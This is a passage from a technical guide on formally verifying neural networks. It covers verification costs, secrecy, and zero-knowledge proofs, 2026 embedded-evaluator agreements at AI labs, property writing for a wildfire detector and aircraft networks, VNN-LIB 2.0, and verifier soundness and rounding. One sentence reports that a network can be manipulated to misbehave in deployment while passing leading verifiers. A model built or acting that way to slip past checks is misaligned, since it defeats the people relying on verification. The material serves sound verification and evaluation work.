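The computing time depends heavily on the property being checked. The 2,011 queries about fire intensity took an average of 226 seconds each on a single processor, or about 126 hours in all. One ordinary server could finish them in a few days. For the blur property, the paper lists 1,251 queries that ran for the full four hours without an answer. Those alone would take about 5,000 hours on a GPU. A fixed-price contract should therefore limit the computing time and state what the developer receives for queries that time out.

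Secrecy is a more difficult objection. The weights are expensive to train, and a competitor who obtained them could use the network without paying for it. The operating ranges of a military or aviation sensor may be more sensitive still. Even a counterexample can be dangerous to share, since one for a malware detector may show an attacker how to disguise a malicious file.

Some developers may fear what verification would reveal about a product already in use. A test failure can be vague or hard to reproduce, whereas a counterexample is an exact input that makes the network violate a written requirement. If the developer keeps selling the product and someone is hurt, the counterexample could become evidence that the company knew about the danger. The company's lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to look, but that would leave any fault in place, and the company may also have trouble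 defending its decision to turn down an available check. How a court would treat either choice depends on the country and the industry.

The two sides can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance what happens to a counterexample. The developer's engineers need to see it first, because it may turn out to be acceptable, as most of the violations in the aircraft study did. If the fault is real, the developer needs time to correct it before publication, and the agreement should set a deadline. Software security has long worked this way. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for outside assessors also include time to fix findings before they are published. A confidentiality clause should still allow warnings to users or regulators about an immediate danger.

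### Proving a property without handing over the network

The simplest way to protect the weights is for the developer to run the verifier on its own machines and give the outside team only the answers. α,β-CROWN is public software, so the developer can install it itself. If the machine has no internet connection, the two sides should check the licences first, because α,β-CROWN needs the commercial program Gurobi for some queries and other tools need MATLAB. Under this arrangement, the outside team has to trust that the developer used the right network and reported every answer. Sending some of the team's members to the site solves part of this problem, but the public still has to trust the team.

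*Zero-knowledge proofs* could remove much of the need for trust. They are a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. The developer first publishes a *commitment*, a short string calculated from the weights. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the developer cannot later switch to different weights without changing it. The developer then proves that the weights used to calculate the string satisfy a certain property.

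To construct the proof, the developer could run an ordinary verifier in private and record its search, including every split and the calculation that settled each case. Checking the record takes only additions, multiplications and comparisons, and zero-knowledge systems can show that someone did such a calculation correctly on hidden numbers. For the heating controller's 2-kilowatt property, the record would contain one split and two short calculations.

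Real networks produce much longer records, with tens of thousands of splits even for a small aircraft network. With the cryptography, every step of the check also takes far more computation than ordinary arithmetic, so published systems have proved properties only of very small networks. FairProof, which Chhavi Yadav and colleagues presented in 2024, proves that a decision about one person would stay the same for similar people. Its test networks had at most ten hidden units in total, across two layers, compared with 300 in an aircraft network.

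Also in 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system zkLLM could prove in under 15 minutes that a much larger network, a language model with 13 billion parameters, had produced a particular output from a particular input. A developer who quotes the 13 billion figure is not describing a proof of safety, because zkLLM's proof covers one pass through the network, while a safety property covers infinitely many inputs and may need a separate calculation for each of thousands of cases.

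A developer could combine the two kinds of proof by proving a property of the committed weights once, then using proofs about single outputs to show that the product still runs on those weights. Zero-knowledge systems usually work with whole numbers, so the developer would have to round the weights and verify the rounded network. Someone who knows the product would still have to judge whether the operating ranges are realistic and the property is worth proving, because cryptography cannot show either.

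### The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI accepted in 2026

Recent agreements at two leading AI companies show how much access developers of very valuable networks will give outsiders. The access was for evaluating the behaviour of large models and the companies' safety practices, not for formal proofs. But the negotiators had to deal with the same problems of secrecy, independence and publication that formal verification would raise.

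In October 2026 Anthropic began giving what it calls employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees use the company's equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, and it decides what falls into them.

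The first results show how much a developer with a right to redact can remove. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe which findings depended on the missing evidence. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning.

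OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. The company announced agreements with four organisations in November 2026, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. One of the four, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, agrees. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's and sets out its terms in detail:

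- Transluce's staff work at OpenAI for six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal evaluations. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides.
- OpenAI approves the individual staff members and pays for the computing, but pays no fee to Transluce.
- OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
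- Transluce can publicly report which requests OpenAI refused and how refusals or redactions affected its conclusions.
- The oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete findings without redactions.

The last of these terms would suit formal verification well. A proof has little value to readers when its input range is secret, as it is for Elbit's blur property. If a regulator or an independent committee received the full property and the network, at least one body outside the developer could check the claim.

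Apollo Research, which is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, offers another useful precedent. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to publicly explain the limits of its work as an essential condition. The terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), also cover what employees tell the evaluators. Apollo can publish such information only if it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal. A verification team depends on engineers' statements about operating ranges and the code around the network, and a mistake in any of them can make a correct proof irrelevant. A signed attestation would make clear who is responsible for each assumption.

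Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's offer of model checkpoints (saved copies of a network during or after training), source code, training data, documentation and conversations with engineers, depending on the needs of each assessment. This covers much of what a verifier needs. But permission to run a checkpoint on OpenAI's machines may not include permission to read its weights or load it into outside software, so a verification team would have to negotiate for both. The team would also have few precedents to cite. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that nobody has settled how to fund them.

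## Writing the properties with the developer's engineers

Conventional software usually starts from written requirements that a verifier can check the program against, whereas a neural network starts from examples, which specify the output only for some inputs. Writing a complete requirement afterwards is seldom possible, because a developer who could define "contains a wildfire" in terms of pixels would have little need for a network to detect one. Amir and colleagues faced this problem in 2022 when they planned the verification of Elbit's wildfire detector. Ideally they would have proved that it recognises every possible wildfire in every possible image, but they found this difficult to formulate rigorously.

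Engineers can usually still state partial requirements. They may not know what score an image should get, but they may know which of two images should score higher. They may also know the range in which a sensible answer must lie, or have a formula that the network is supposed to approximate. The verification team must turn this knowledge into a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the outputs, while preserving what the engineers meant.

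### The detector and its simulated fires

The first of the two networks in Elbit's detector searches the stream of infrared images for suspicious areas. For each area, the second network receives two crops of 25 by 25 pixels, one from an earlier frame without a fire and one from the current frame. It returns a score, and the system raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold, τ. The proofs concern only the second network, so they do not cover fires that the first one misses.

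The engineers train and test the detector on simulated fires. A simulator takes a real recording without a fire and adds a fire signal to the later frame, a step the team calls planting. An early fire seen from far away is smaller than a pixel, so adding its signal to the background is a good approximation. Amir and colleagues write that this is common practice and that Elbit's clients accept it.

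Planting also gives the verification team something to work with, because it provides a formula for images that certainly contain a fire. Refaeli and colleagues write it as

x(α; b, t) = (b₁, b₂ + αt)

where b₁ and b₂ are the two background frames, t is the pattern of the fire and α is its intensity. The baseline fire has α = 1, and α = 2 doubles its signal.

### A stronger fire should not score lower

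The 2022 plan defined a property called *local consistency*. For one background and one fire pattern, a higher intensity must never lead to a lower score:

if α₁ ≥ α₂, then f(x(α₁; b, t)) ≥ f(x(α₂; b, t))

Here f is the second network. *Global consistency* is the same requirement for all backgrounds and all fires, which is much harder to prove because there may be infinitely many of both.

The 2026 study checked a narrower version of local consistency, which compares each intensity only with the baseline:

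f(x(α; b, t)) ≥ f(x(1; b, t)) for every α from 1 to 2

Suppose the scores at intensities 1, 1.5 and 2 are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7. They satisfy the narrower version but not the original, because the score falls between 1.5 and 2. The narrower version may be enough for Elbit's clients, since it guarantees that if the baseline fire raises an alarm, the same fire at up to twice the intensity will too. It is also easier to verify, because the team can calculate the baseline score beforehand and treat it as a constant. Comparing two arbitrary intensities would require two copies of the network.

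The next step was to express "the same image with a stronger fire" in a form that a verifier accepts. Verifiers expect limits on the network's inputs, which in this case are 1,250 pixel values. Letting each pixel vary separately would include a vast number of images that no fire could produce. Refaeli and colleagues instead placed an extra layer in front of the detector, with a single input s and 1,250 outputs:

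L(s) = b + s × t

The layer's biases are the background and its weights are the fire pattern, with zeros for the earlier frame. If a crop had only three pixels, with background values 10, 12 and 11 and a fire pattern of 0, 4 and 2, the layer would produce 10, 16 and 13 for s = 1, and 10, 20 and 15 for s = 2. Every image in the query lies on the straight line between these two. The extra layer and the detector form an ordinary network with one input, and the query is a search for an s between 1 and 2 that brings the score below the baseline.

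The team built one such query for each of the 2,011 recorded backgrounds and ran them with α,β-CROWN. The verifier settled every query within five minutes. It proved the property for 1,134 backgrounds and found a counterexample for the other 877 (44%).

A fall in the score from 0.99 to 0.98 violates the property even though the system still raises the alarm, so this 44% is not a rate of missed fires. Refaeli and colleagues do not report how far the scores fell, or how often they fell below τ. Some of the falls could be tiny, because the property leaves no margin. Its two sides are equal at s = 1, so even a rounding error close to that point could look like a violation. A team that only wanted to know whether stronger fires still raise an alarm could take the fires the system detects at baseline and require a score of at least τ for every s from 1 to 2. This requirement is weaker, so it would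 hold for at least as many of those fires, and every counterexample would be a missed fire.

### A fire should stay detectable through any admissible blur

The second property concerns the blur that differs slightly from one sensor to the next. The manufacturer's function ψ describes how it spreads the fire's light over neighbouring pixels. Its inputs are the fire's position within the central pixel, x and y, and a number σ that depends on how the unit was made. Its output is the share of the fire's energy that reaches each pixel in a 5 by 5 patch, and multiplying by the intensity I gives the signal itself. The property is

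f(E(I × ψ(x, y, σ))) ≥ τ for all admissible x, y, σ and I

where E adds the patch to the middle of the current frame. Both x and y range from −0.5 to 0.5, which covers the whole central pixel.

The manufacturer's function is a nonlinear simulation that current verifiers cannot process, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a small network, B, to imitate it. They sampled combinations of the four numbers, calculated the exact patch for each and trained B to reproduce the results. B has three hidden layers with 256 units in total. They connected B to the detector through a fixed layer that adds the patch to the background, to form a single network with four inputs.

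Using B introduces an error because its patches differ slightly from the real ones. The error was smaller than the sensor's noise on both the training data and a separate validation set, so the team considers it negligible. This is a reasonable engineering argument, but the result is still not a proof about the real sensor. The validation set contains only a sample of the possible inputs, and B could be less accurate on inputs outside that sample. The property also does not account for noise, so even an error below the noise level might change the outcome when a score is very close to τ.

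Engineers could close this gap in two steps. They would first have to prove that no pixel in B's patch is ever off by more than some amount δ. They could then verify the stronger property

f(E(B(x, y, σ, I) + e)) ≥ τ for all admissible x, y, σ and I, and every error e of at most δ per pixel

Any real patch equals B's patch plus some error of this size, so the proof would also cover the real sensor. But e adds 25 inputs to a query that was already hard to verify with four. Refaeli and colleagues plan to verify B in future work.

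The results for the two properties were very different:

| | Intensity | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that vary | 1 | 4 |
| Hardware per query | one processor | one GPU |
| Proved | 1,134 | 548 |
| Counterexample found | 877 | 212 |
| Unsettled after four hours | none | 1,251 |
| Average time for a proof | 237 seconds | 8,014 seconds |
| Average time for a counterexample | 212 seconds | 44 seconds |

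The extra inputs are a likely cause of the difference, since the verifier has to cover a four-dimensional region instead of a line. The size of the network does not explain it, because B adds only 256 hidden values to the almost 40,000 that the detector's layers calculate for each image.

Many of the 62% of blur queries left unsettled may be true, though this is a guess based on running times. The verifier usually found counterexamples in under a minute, while the average proof took more than half of the four hours allowed, so a longer limit would probably yield more proofs.

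The paper gives an average time of 2,188 seconds for all blur queries, but this counts each timeout as zero seconds. Counting each timeout as four hours raises the average to about 11,100 seconds, or just over three hours. The paper also gives two different numbers of blur queries: 1,698 in its description of the experiment and 2,011 in its results. The counts in the table add up to 2,011.

The 212 counterexamples are probably the most useful result for Elbit. The engineers had found the lowest intensity in the query, I₀, satisfactory in randomised simulations. For 212 backgrounds, the verifier still found a fire of at least that intensity that the detector would miss, given a particular position and blur. Because B only imitates the manufacturer's function, the engineers should rerun each case with the function itself, which takes a single calculation. How urgent the findings are depends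 on whether the detector is already in use, which is unclear from the paper.

### Properties for aircraft parts

Collins Aerospace wrote its properties for networks that estimate how much longer a mechanical part, such as a bearing, will last. Maintenance crews could use the estimate to replace a part when it needs replacing instead of on a fixed schedule. The three networks each take 400 to 800 numbers, which are sensor readings from a series of successive moments. The company's description, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, lists three types of property:

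- *Robustness*: the estimate must stay stable when a few readings change. Between 2 and 16 of the inputs vary, by 5% to 40%.
- *Monotonicity*: the estimate must move in the expected direction when readings shift by 5% to 20%. A part that shows more wear, for example, should not get a longer estimate.
- *If-then rules*: when certain inputs lie within given ranges, the estimate must lie within an expected range too.

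The first two kinds of property are local, and a script generates them around randomly chosen test points. If-then rules can cover a much larger region, but someone has to know which estimates would be plausible there.

All three require knowledge of the part. A verification team cannot tell from the network file whether a rising reading indicates wear or just a different phase of flight. Robustness and monotonicity can also conflict. A 40% jump in vibration might be a faulty reading that the network should ignore, or the first sign of a failing bearing, which it should respond to. Only someone who knows the bearing and its sensors can decide how large a change belongs in each property. In *Benchmark*, Kirov and Rollini (2024) thank two people for feedback on the estimator and its properties, and for supplying the bearing data.

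Checking even a simple expectation can uncover a fault. In slides on the company's research, Cofer (2023) describes using the verifier Marabou to analyse a Boeing collision-avoidance network. As expected, the aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended.

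Specifications are easier to write when a network approximates a function that the engineers already have. In a talk published by MathWorks, Collins Aerospace presents a method for networks with few inputs. It divides the input space into regions and requires the network's error to stay below a threshold everywhere in each region. The regions can cover every possible input, unlike properties built around individual test points. The method only works if a reliable reference function exists, and a company that has one must have another reason to use a network, such as speed or memory.

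### Requirements for learned database and network components

Researchers have also proposed neural networks to replace parts of databases, video players and internet protocols. Lin, He and colleagues collected six such applications in *NN4SysBench* and wrote properties for them. Several properties did not fit the standard form of one network with a range of inputs and a condition on its output, so the researchers had to rebuild the networks to accommodate these properties.

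| Requirement | Example | How it becomes a standard query |
|---|---|---|
| Output within a range | A database index predicts a record's position to within a set error | Match each range of keys to a range of positions |
| Monotonicity | A broader database search never has a lower estimated number of results | Put two copies of the network side by side and subtract their outputs |
| Change over time | A sender eventually speeds up once congestion has cleared | Connect several copies in a row, so that each output feeds the next copy |
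| Limited error rate | A filter rarely gives a wrong answer about whether an item is in a set | Divide the inputs into small regions and count those the verifier can prove |

Each conversion has a drawback. The database index needs about 150,000 pairs of ranges to cover its keys. Doubling the network to check monotonicity made verification slower. On the largest video-streaming network, α,β-CROWN took about 9 seconds per monotonicity query and about 6 seconds per output-range query. The congestion requirement loses some of its meaning because "eventually" has to become a fixed number of steps.

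For the filter, the researchers divided a map into 10,000 rectangles. If the verifier proves the filter correct on 9,900 of them, the filter is correct on at least 99% of the map. The true share may be higher, because one tiny fault makes the whole rectangle count as faulty. But this is a share of the map's area, so a filter that fails in one busy city could still give many wrong answers.

Some networks needed more drastic changes. The learned index, for example, went from a tree of small networks to a single network. Lin and colleagues therefore publish two versions of the benchmark, one with the original designs and one that current verifiers can handle. They warn that a violation in their retrained networks does not necessarily mean the original system is unsafe. They also describe many of the properties as "better-to-obey" rather than "have-to-obey", because they based the properties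 on their own understanding of the applications. A developer's engineers could say which properties are essential.

### Writing properties in the engineers' own units

Engineers think in metres and degrees, but many networks take inputs that other software has rescaled. A property therefore exists in two versions, one the engineers can read and one the verifier can use. *Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, calls the difficulty of connecting the two versions the *embedding gap*. Their tool, also called Vehicle, lets engineers write the property in physical units and derives the verifier's queries from it.

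Their example is a car that a small network keeps on a straight road, 6 metres wide, in a changing crosswind. A separate proof about the car's motion shows that it will stay on the road if the network meets one condition. Whenever the current sensor reading c and the previous reading p are both within 3.25 metres of the road's centre, the network's output v, a change in sideways speed, must satisfy

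−1.25 < v + 2c − p < 1.25

The network does not receive c and p directly. Other software first rescales them from the range −4 to 4 metres to the range 0 to 1, so c = 8x₀ − 4 and p = 8x₁ − 4, where x₀ and x₁ are the network's inputs. Substituting these gives

v + 2c − p = v + 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4

The limits of 3.25 metres on either side become 0.09375 and 0.90625. Vehicle produces two queries for the verifier Marabou, one for each way of breaking the condition. For the first, Marabou searches for inputs where v + 16x₀ − 8x₁ is at most 2.75, and for the second, it searches for inputs where the sum is at least 5.25. If neither query has a solution, the condition holds.

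An engineer who knows the car can check the version in metres but might not notice a wrong sign in the rescaled one. With Vehicle, nobody has to write the rescaled version by hand. The engineers still have to describe the rescaling correctly, because Vehicle relies on their description.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 can express

The query language, VNN-LIB, made many of these workarounds necessary. Version 1.0 allowed only one network with one input and one output, each of which could be an array of numbers. It also had no official grammar, so different verifiers accepted slightly different versions. Daggitt (2025) announced its replacement on 14 December 2025 in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*.

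In the new version, a query can use several networks, or several copies of one. Suppose the engineers behind the heating controller want to prove that a warmer room never gets more heating, for temperatures from 25 to 35 degrees. Apart from an opening line with the version number, the query would be:

```
(declare-network heater
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(declare-network heater2
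  (equal-to heater)
  (declare-input V real [1])
  (declare-output W real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 25.0))
(assert (<= V[0] 35.0))
(assert (<= X[0] V[0]))
(assert (> W[0] Y[0]))
```

X and V are two room temperatures, and Y and W are the corresponding heating powers. The assertions describe a violation, in which V is at least as high as X but W is greater than Y. The faulty controller produces a violation at X = 30 and V = 30.3, where the power rises from 0 to 1 kilowatt.

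The "equal-to" line means that both declarations refer to the same network file. In version 1.0, the engineers would have had to merge two copies into a new file, as Lin and colleagues did. Roy and colleagues object to merging because the verifier can no longer reuse what it derives about one copy for the other, and because the file it checks is not the one that runs in the product.

A similar declaration, "isomorphic-to", is for networks with the same structure but different weights. A developer could use it to check that a retrained network's output never differs from the old one's by more than a set amount. A query can also place conditions on values inside the network, or on networks with several inputs, such as an image and a list of facts about it. Each query must specify the type of number. "Real", used in the example, lets the verifier ignore rounding, but the answer may then be wrong.

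Version 2.0 also allows conditions that involve inputs and outputs together. The benchmark for the aircraft taxiing network needed one, because its property compares the output with a formula based on the input. Its proposers had to change the network so that it also returned its inputs, but now an assertion can state the comparison directly. The wildfire team could probably also leave its detector unmodified by declaring B and the detector as separate networks and using assertions to link B's patch to the central pixels.

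The language still cannot express some requirements. Assertions can add, subtract, multiply and compare numbers, but they cannot include a sine or cosine, so the power-grid benchmark calculates these inside the network. The language also cannot express a probability or an unlimited stretch of time. A verifier may also support only part of the language. Ladner and colleagues report that all 24 benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 competition included a version in the new format, and that the tools could read most of them. The tools went back to the old format when they could not read something in the new one. Four benchmarks in a second track, including one on monotonicity in the ACAS Xu networks, existed only in the new format.

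### How a property can go wrong

A verifier can answer a query correctly even if the query does not express what the engineers meant. The most common risk is probably that a property is too narrow. The wildfire proofs, for example, cover a fire that becomes brighter while its shape and background stay the same. They do not cover a fire that has spread over several pixels, or one that was already visible in the earlier frame, which Elbit handles with separate software. A developer with recordings from real operation can measure such gaps by counting how many recorded inputs the property covers.

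Properties can also become narrower during a project. Refaeli and colleagues treat a timeout as a reason to refine the input limits, among other changes. This is harmless if the excluded inputs cannot occur. But if a team keeps shrinking the range until the verifier returns UNSAT, it ends up with a property that the network satisfies rather than the one the product needs. An engineer who knows the sensor should approve each change and record the reason for it.

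Some properties are also too weak to rule out a useless network. A detector that gave every image the same score would pass all 2,011 intensity queries. If it always gave the maximum score, it would pass every blur query too, although it would raise an alarm wherever the aircraft flew. Neither property limits false alarms, and Elbit relies on tests with recorded flights to check for them. Engineers can look for such weaknesses by running their queries on deliberately broken networks. If a network with a constant output passes every query, they need to add another property or state what they are leaving to tests.

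A property is *vacuous* if no input meets its conditions. Suppose an engineer swaps two numbers and asks for room temperatures above 35 and below 25 degrees. No such temperature exists, so the verifier finds no counterexample and returns UNSAT, as it would for a real proof. The type checker for VNN-LIB 2.0 would not catch the mistake, because the query is grammatically correct. The engineers can catch it by removing the condition on the output and running the query again. The result should now be SAT, because any allowed input satisfies the query. If it is still UNSAT, no inputs are allowed. This check does not help if the allowed inputs meet the conditions but could never occur in practice, such as sensor readings that no real bearing could produce together. Someone who knows the equipment has to look at a few examples from the allowed set.

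Finally, a property may be true only of a stand-in, such as the imitation of the blur function or the single network that replaced the tree of small ones. The engineers can easily check a counterexample by running the same input through the real system. They can't check a proof this way, so it applies to the real system only if they can bound how much the stand-in differs from that system and include the bound in the query. If they can't, they should name the stand-in whenever they report the result.

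## Checking that the proof holds for the software that runs

A verifier's UNSAT result applies to a network file and may not hold for the product. The verifier may have a bug, the product may compute slightly different numbers than the equations in the file give, or the developer may have changed the network since. Each of these problems needs a separate fix.

### Verifiers that give wrong answers

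Anyone can check a SAT answer by running the network on the counterexample. An UNSAT answer is harder to check because it depends on thousands of calculations inside a complicated program. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues penalised eight of the 13 tools for a total of 1,135 answers. A penalty could be for a false proof or for a missing or invalid counterexample. Most were probably for counterexamples, since 955 went to Agate, an early prototype with a last-minute bug in its handling of them. NeuralSAT had 94 penalties and nnenum 58. The published counts don't separate the two kinds of error, so they can't be used to calculate any tool's rate of false proofs.

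The organisers accept a property as true when no tool finds a counterexample, so a false proof can earn full points. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs. Its developer describes its UNSAT answers as "high-confidence but unsound", yet it received credit for 204 proofs in the main track. On the image generators, it received two penalties and credit for nine proofs, one more than any other tool.

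A false proof can go unnoticed for some time. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recounts that in 2023 Marabou's team reported proofs for every query in the vision transformer benchmark. No participant had found a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. ACT's 200 proofs on the same benchmark in 2026 also need rechecking before anyone relies on them.

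Researchers have therefore built queries with known answers. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester created the SAT ReLU benchmark by turning 100 logical formulas into networks, much as the proof that verification is NP-complete does. Half the formulas are satisfiable, so half the queries have a counterexample.

Zhou and colleagues test verifiers by hiding counterexamples in trained networks. They pick a random point near an ordinary input and train the network to misclassify it by a small margin. At the same time, they train the network to resist the automated searches that verifiers run before attempting a proof. They then discard any planted point that a stronger search can find. The full collection has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, and it revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

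The version that Kaulen and colleagues included in the 2025 competition had a counterexample for every query, so any UNSAT answer pointed to a bug. The 2026 version also contains true properties. The table gives the results of six tools on both benchmarks.

| Tool | SAT ReLU: correct, of 100 | SAT ReLU: penalties | SoundnessBench: proofs | SoundnessBench: counterexamples | SoundnessBench: penalties |
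|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 100 | 0 | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 100 | 0 | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 100 | 0 | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 89 | 0 | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| CORA | 99 | 1 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 65 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN received its only penalty on a query that no tool settled. It would have earned points if it alone had answered UNSAT, so it probably submitted an invalid counterexample. Its team also proposed the benchmark, which may have helped the team prepare.

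SuperSimple's simple search finds most of the known counterexamples in the competition as a whole, but it found none of the 45 here. Developers of safety-critical networks often train them to resist this kind of search. A failed search is weak evidence that such a network has no faults, because the training may have made faults harder to find without removing them.

The competition's version of SoundnessBench uses only common layers and ReLUs, so a good score is weak evidence of how well a tool handles attention or sine functions. To test these, a verification team can plant a counterexample in a network with the developer's architecture. It can also run the real network on random allowed inputs and check that every hidden value stays within the verifier's limits. ACT has this test built in. A value outside its limits indicates a bug or a rounding difference, even if the verifier's final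 answer is right.

Checking the result with a second verifier also helps, provided the two don't share code. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN both use the auto_LiRPA library to calculate bounds, so a bug in the library could cause errors in both.

### Rounding in counterexamples and in the search

Suppose the engineers want to prove that the heating controller's power never exceeds 1 kilowatt between 25 and 35 degrees. In exact arithmetic this is true, because the power peaks at exactly 1 kilowatt. Earlier competitions allowed a counterexample to violate a constraint by a small amount, to allow for rounding errors. So one tool could prove the property while another submitted 30.3 degrees as a counterexample, and both would count as correct.

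The stricter 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy the original limits exactly, and the organisers recalculate the output with fixed versions of the software on a CPU. If that output misses the condition by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample does not count against a tool that answered UNSAT. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on rounding in their reference software.

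Rounding also affects the search. A query on a large network can take Reluplex millions of pivots, and exact arithmetic would make each at least ten times slower, so Katz and colleagues used rounded numbers and checked them after every 5,000 pivots. The program substituted its current values into the original equations and added up the discrepancies. If the total exceeded 10⁻⁶, it rebuilt its working equations from the originals. Rebuilding took far fewer pivots than the search had, so it introduced less error. Most experiments needed no more than two rebuilds. The safeguard makes a wrong answer less likely but does not rule one out.

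Bound propagation allows a stronger safeguard. The verifier can round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that rounding can only loosen the limits. PyRAT's developers say their tool is sound in this respect when it runs on a CPU.

### Proofs that a second program can check

A record of the verifier's search, like the one a zero-knowledge proof would start from, is also useful without the cryptography. Researchers call it a *certificate*, and a much simpler program can check it. Take the earlier query about the network that computes |x|, with x between −0.4 and 0.4 and a required output of at least 0.5. The certificate would list one split and a contradiction for each case. In the active case, for example:

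y = x, x ≤ 0.4 and y ≥ 0.5, which together give 0.5 ≤ 0.4

With more variables, the checker has to multiply each inequality by some number before adding them up. By Farkas' lemma, suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. The verifier finds these multipliers, and the checker repeats the sum in exact arithmetic and confirms that the cases cover every possibility.

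Omri Isac, Clark Barrett, Min Zhang and Guy Katz added certificates of this kind to Marabou in 2022. They reported that this almost always succeeded on the ACAS Xu networks and added little to the running time. The certificates can still be long, because they need an entry for every case.

Zhou and colleagues note that such methods work only with a particular verifier. Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer have since proposed a common format for several verifiers and tested a checker for it on 400 queries about 16 networks. Ladner and colleagues describe compulsory certificates as a longer-term goal for the competition, so a developer with a large image network should not expect a certificate yet.

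α,β-CROWN could in principle supply certificates too, since a checker could take the slopes and multipliers the verifier found and recalculate each limit exactly. For a network with millions of parameters and thousands of cases, however, this would take a lot of storage and computation.

### Why the deployed program computes different numbers

Even a perfect certificate applies only to the network as a mathematical function. Most programs run the network in *floating-point arithmetic*, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits and rounds off the rest.

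Rounding the weights to store them can change the verifier's answer. The heating controller's thresholds of 30.2 and 30.3 have no exact binary form. If the program stores them in 64 bits, the power peaks at about 1.000000000000014 kilowatts, and if it stores them in 32 bits, the peak is about 0.999985. The property that the power never exceeds 1 kilowatt is therefore false for the 64-bit program and true for the 32-bit one, although the difference in heat is negligible.

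The order of operations matters as well. With 64 bits, whole numbers just above 2⁵³ are two apart, so the computer cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1. If it calculates

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³

from left to right, it rounds the first sum to 2⁵³ and returns 0. If it calculates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 instead, it returns 1, the correct answer. A unit in a neural network may add thousands of products, and their order depends on the hardware, the software library and how the program divides the work among processors. On some systems it varies from run to run.

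Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, conclude that verifiers have been proving properties of the network as computed in exact arithmetic, not of the deployed program. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its limits contain the exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program can produce. The sum above shows how a verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. A verifier that computes 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 from left to right never has to round, so both its limits are 1, which is the exact result. A deployed program that adds 1 to 2⁵³ before subtracting 2⁵³ returns 0, which is outside those limits.

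A verifier can include the program's answer in its range by following the program's order of operations and rounding its limits outwards. For 2⁵³ + 1, it gets a range from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 2. After it subtracts 2⁵³, the range is 0 to 2, which includes the program's answer. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not help, because it would also return 1. Szász and colleagues prove that interval limits are practically sound when the program always uses one known order and the verifier follows it.

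The researchers prove that no such guarantee exists if the order is unknown or varies. Simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always find the order that gives the lowest result, and the researchers suspect that finding it is NP-hard. Straight-line methods such as CROWN have the same weakness, because for a sum of constants they reduce to the interval calculation.

Szász and colleagues also showed that someone can manipulate a network so that it misbehaves in certain deployments even though leading verifiers approve it.

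### When an honest developer needs to worry

An honest developer has little reason to expect differences that large. Ordinary training rarely produces sums in which very large numbers cancel, so rounding usually changes an output only slightly. Such a small change matters mainly when a property holds with almost no margin.

Monotonicity is a common example of a property that can hold in exact arithmetic but fail in the software. The activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x rises, but Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) show in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that its 32-bit version can. It returns 0.9375 for x = 15 and about 0.93749994 for an x roughly 0.000003 higher. A developer who promises that a more worn bearing never gets a longer estimate of remaining life would be wrong by a tiny amount. Writing the property to allow a small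 increase in the estimate would avoid the problem.

Local robustness can fail in the same way when two scores are nearly tied. The risk grows if the product uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers to save time and memory, because each rounding step is much coarser.

Honest developers also make ordinary programming mistakes, which can do more damage than rounding. Manino and colleagues mention a $370 million rocket that was lost because of a faulty conversion between number types. Comparing the product with the verified file would often reveal a similar mistake in the code around a neural network.

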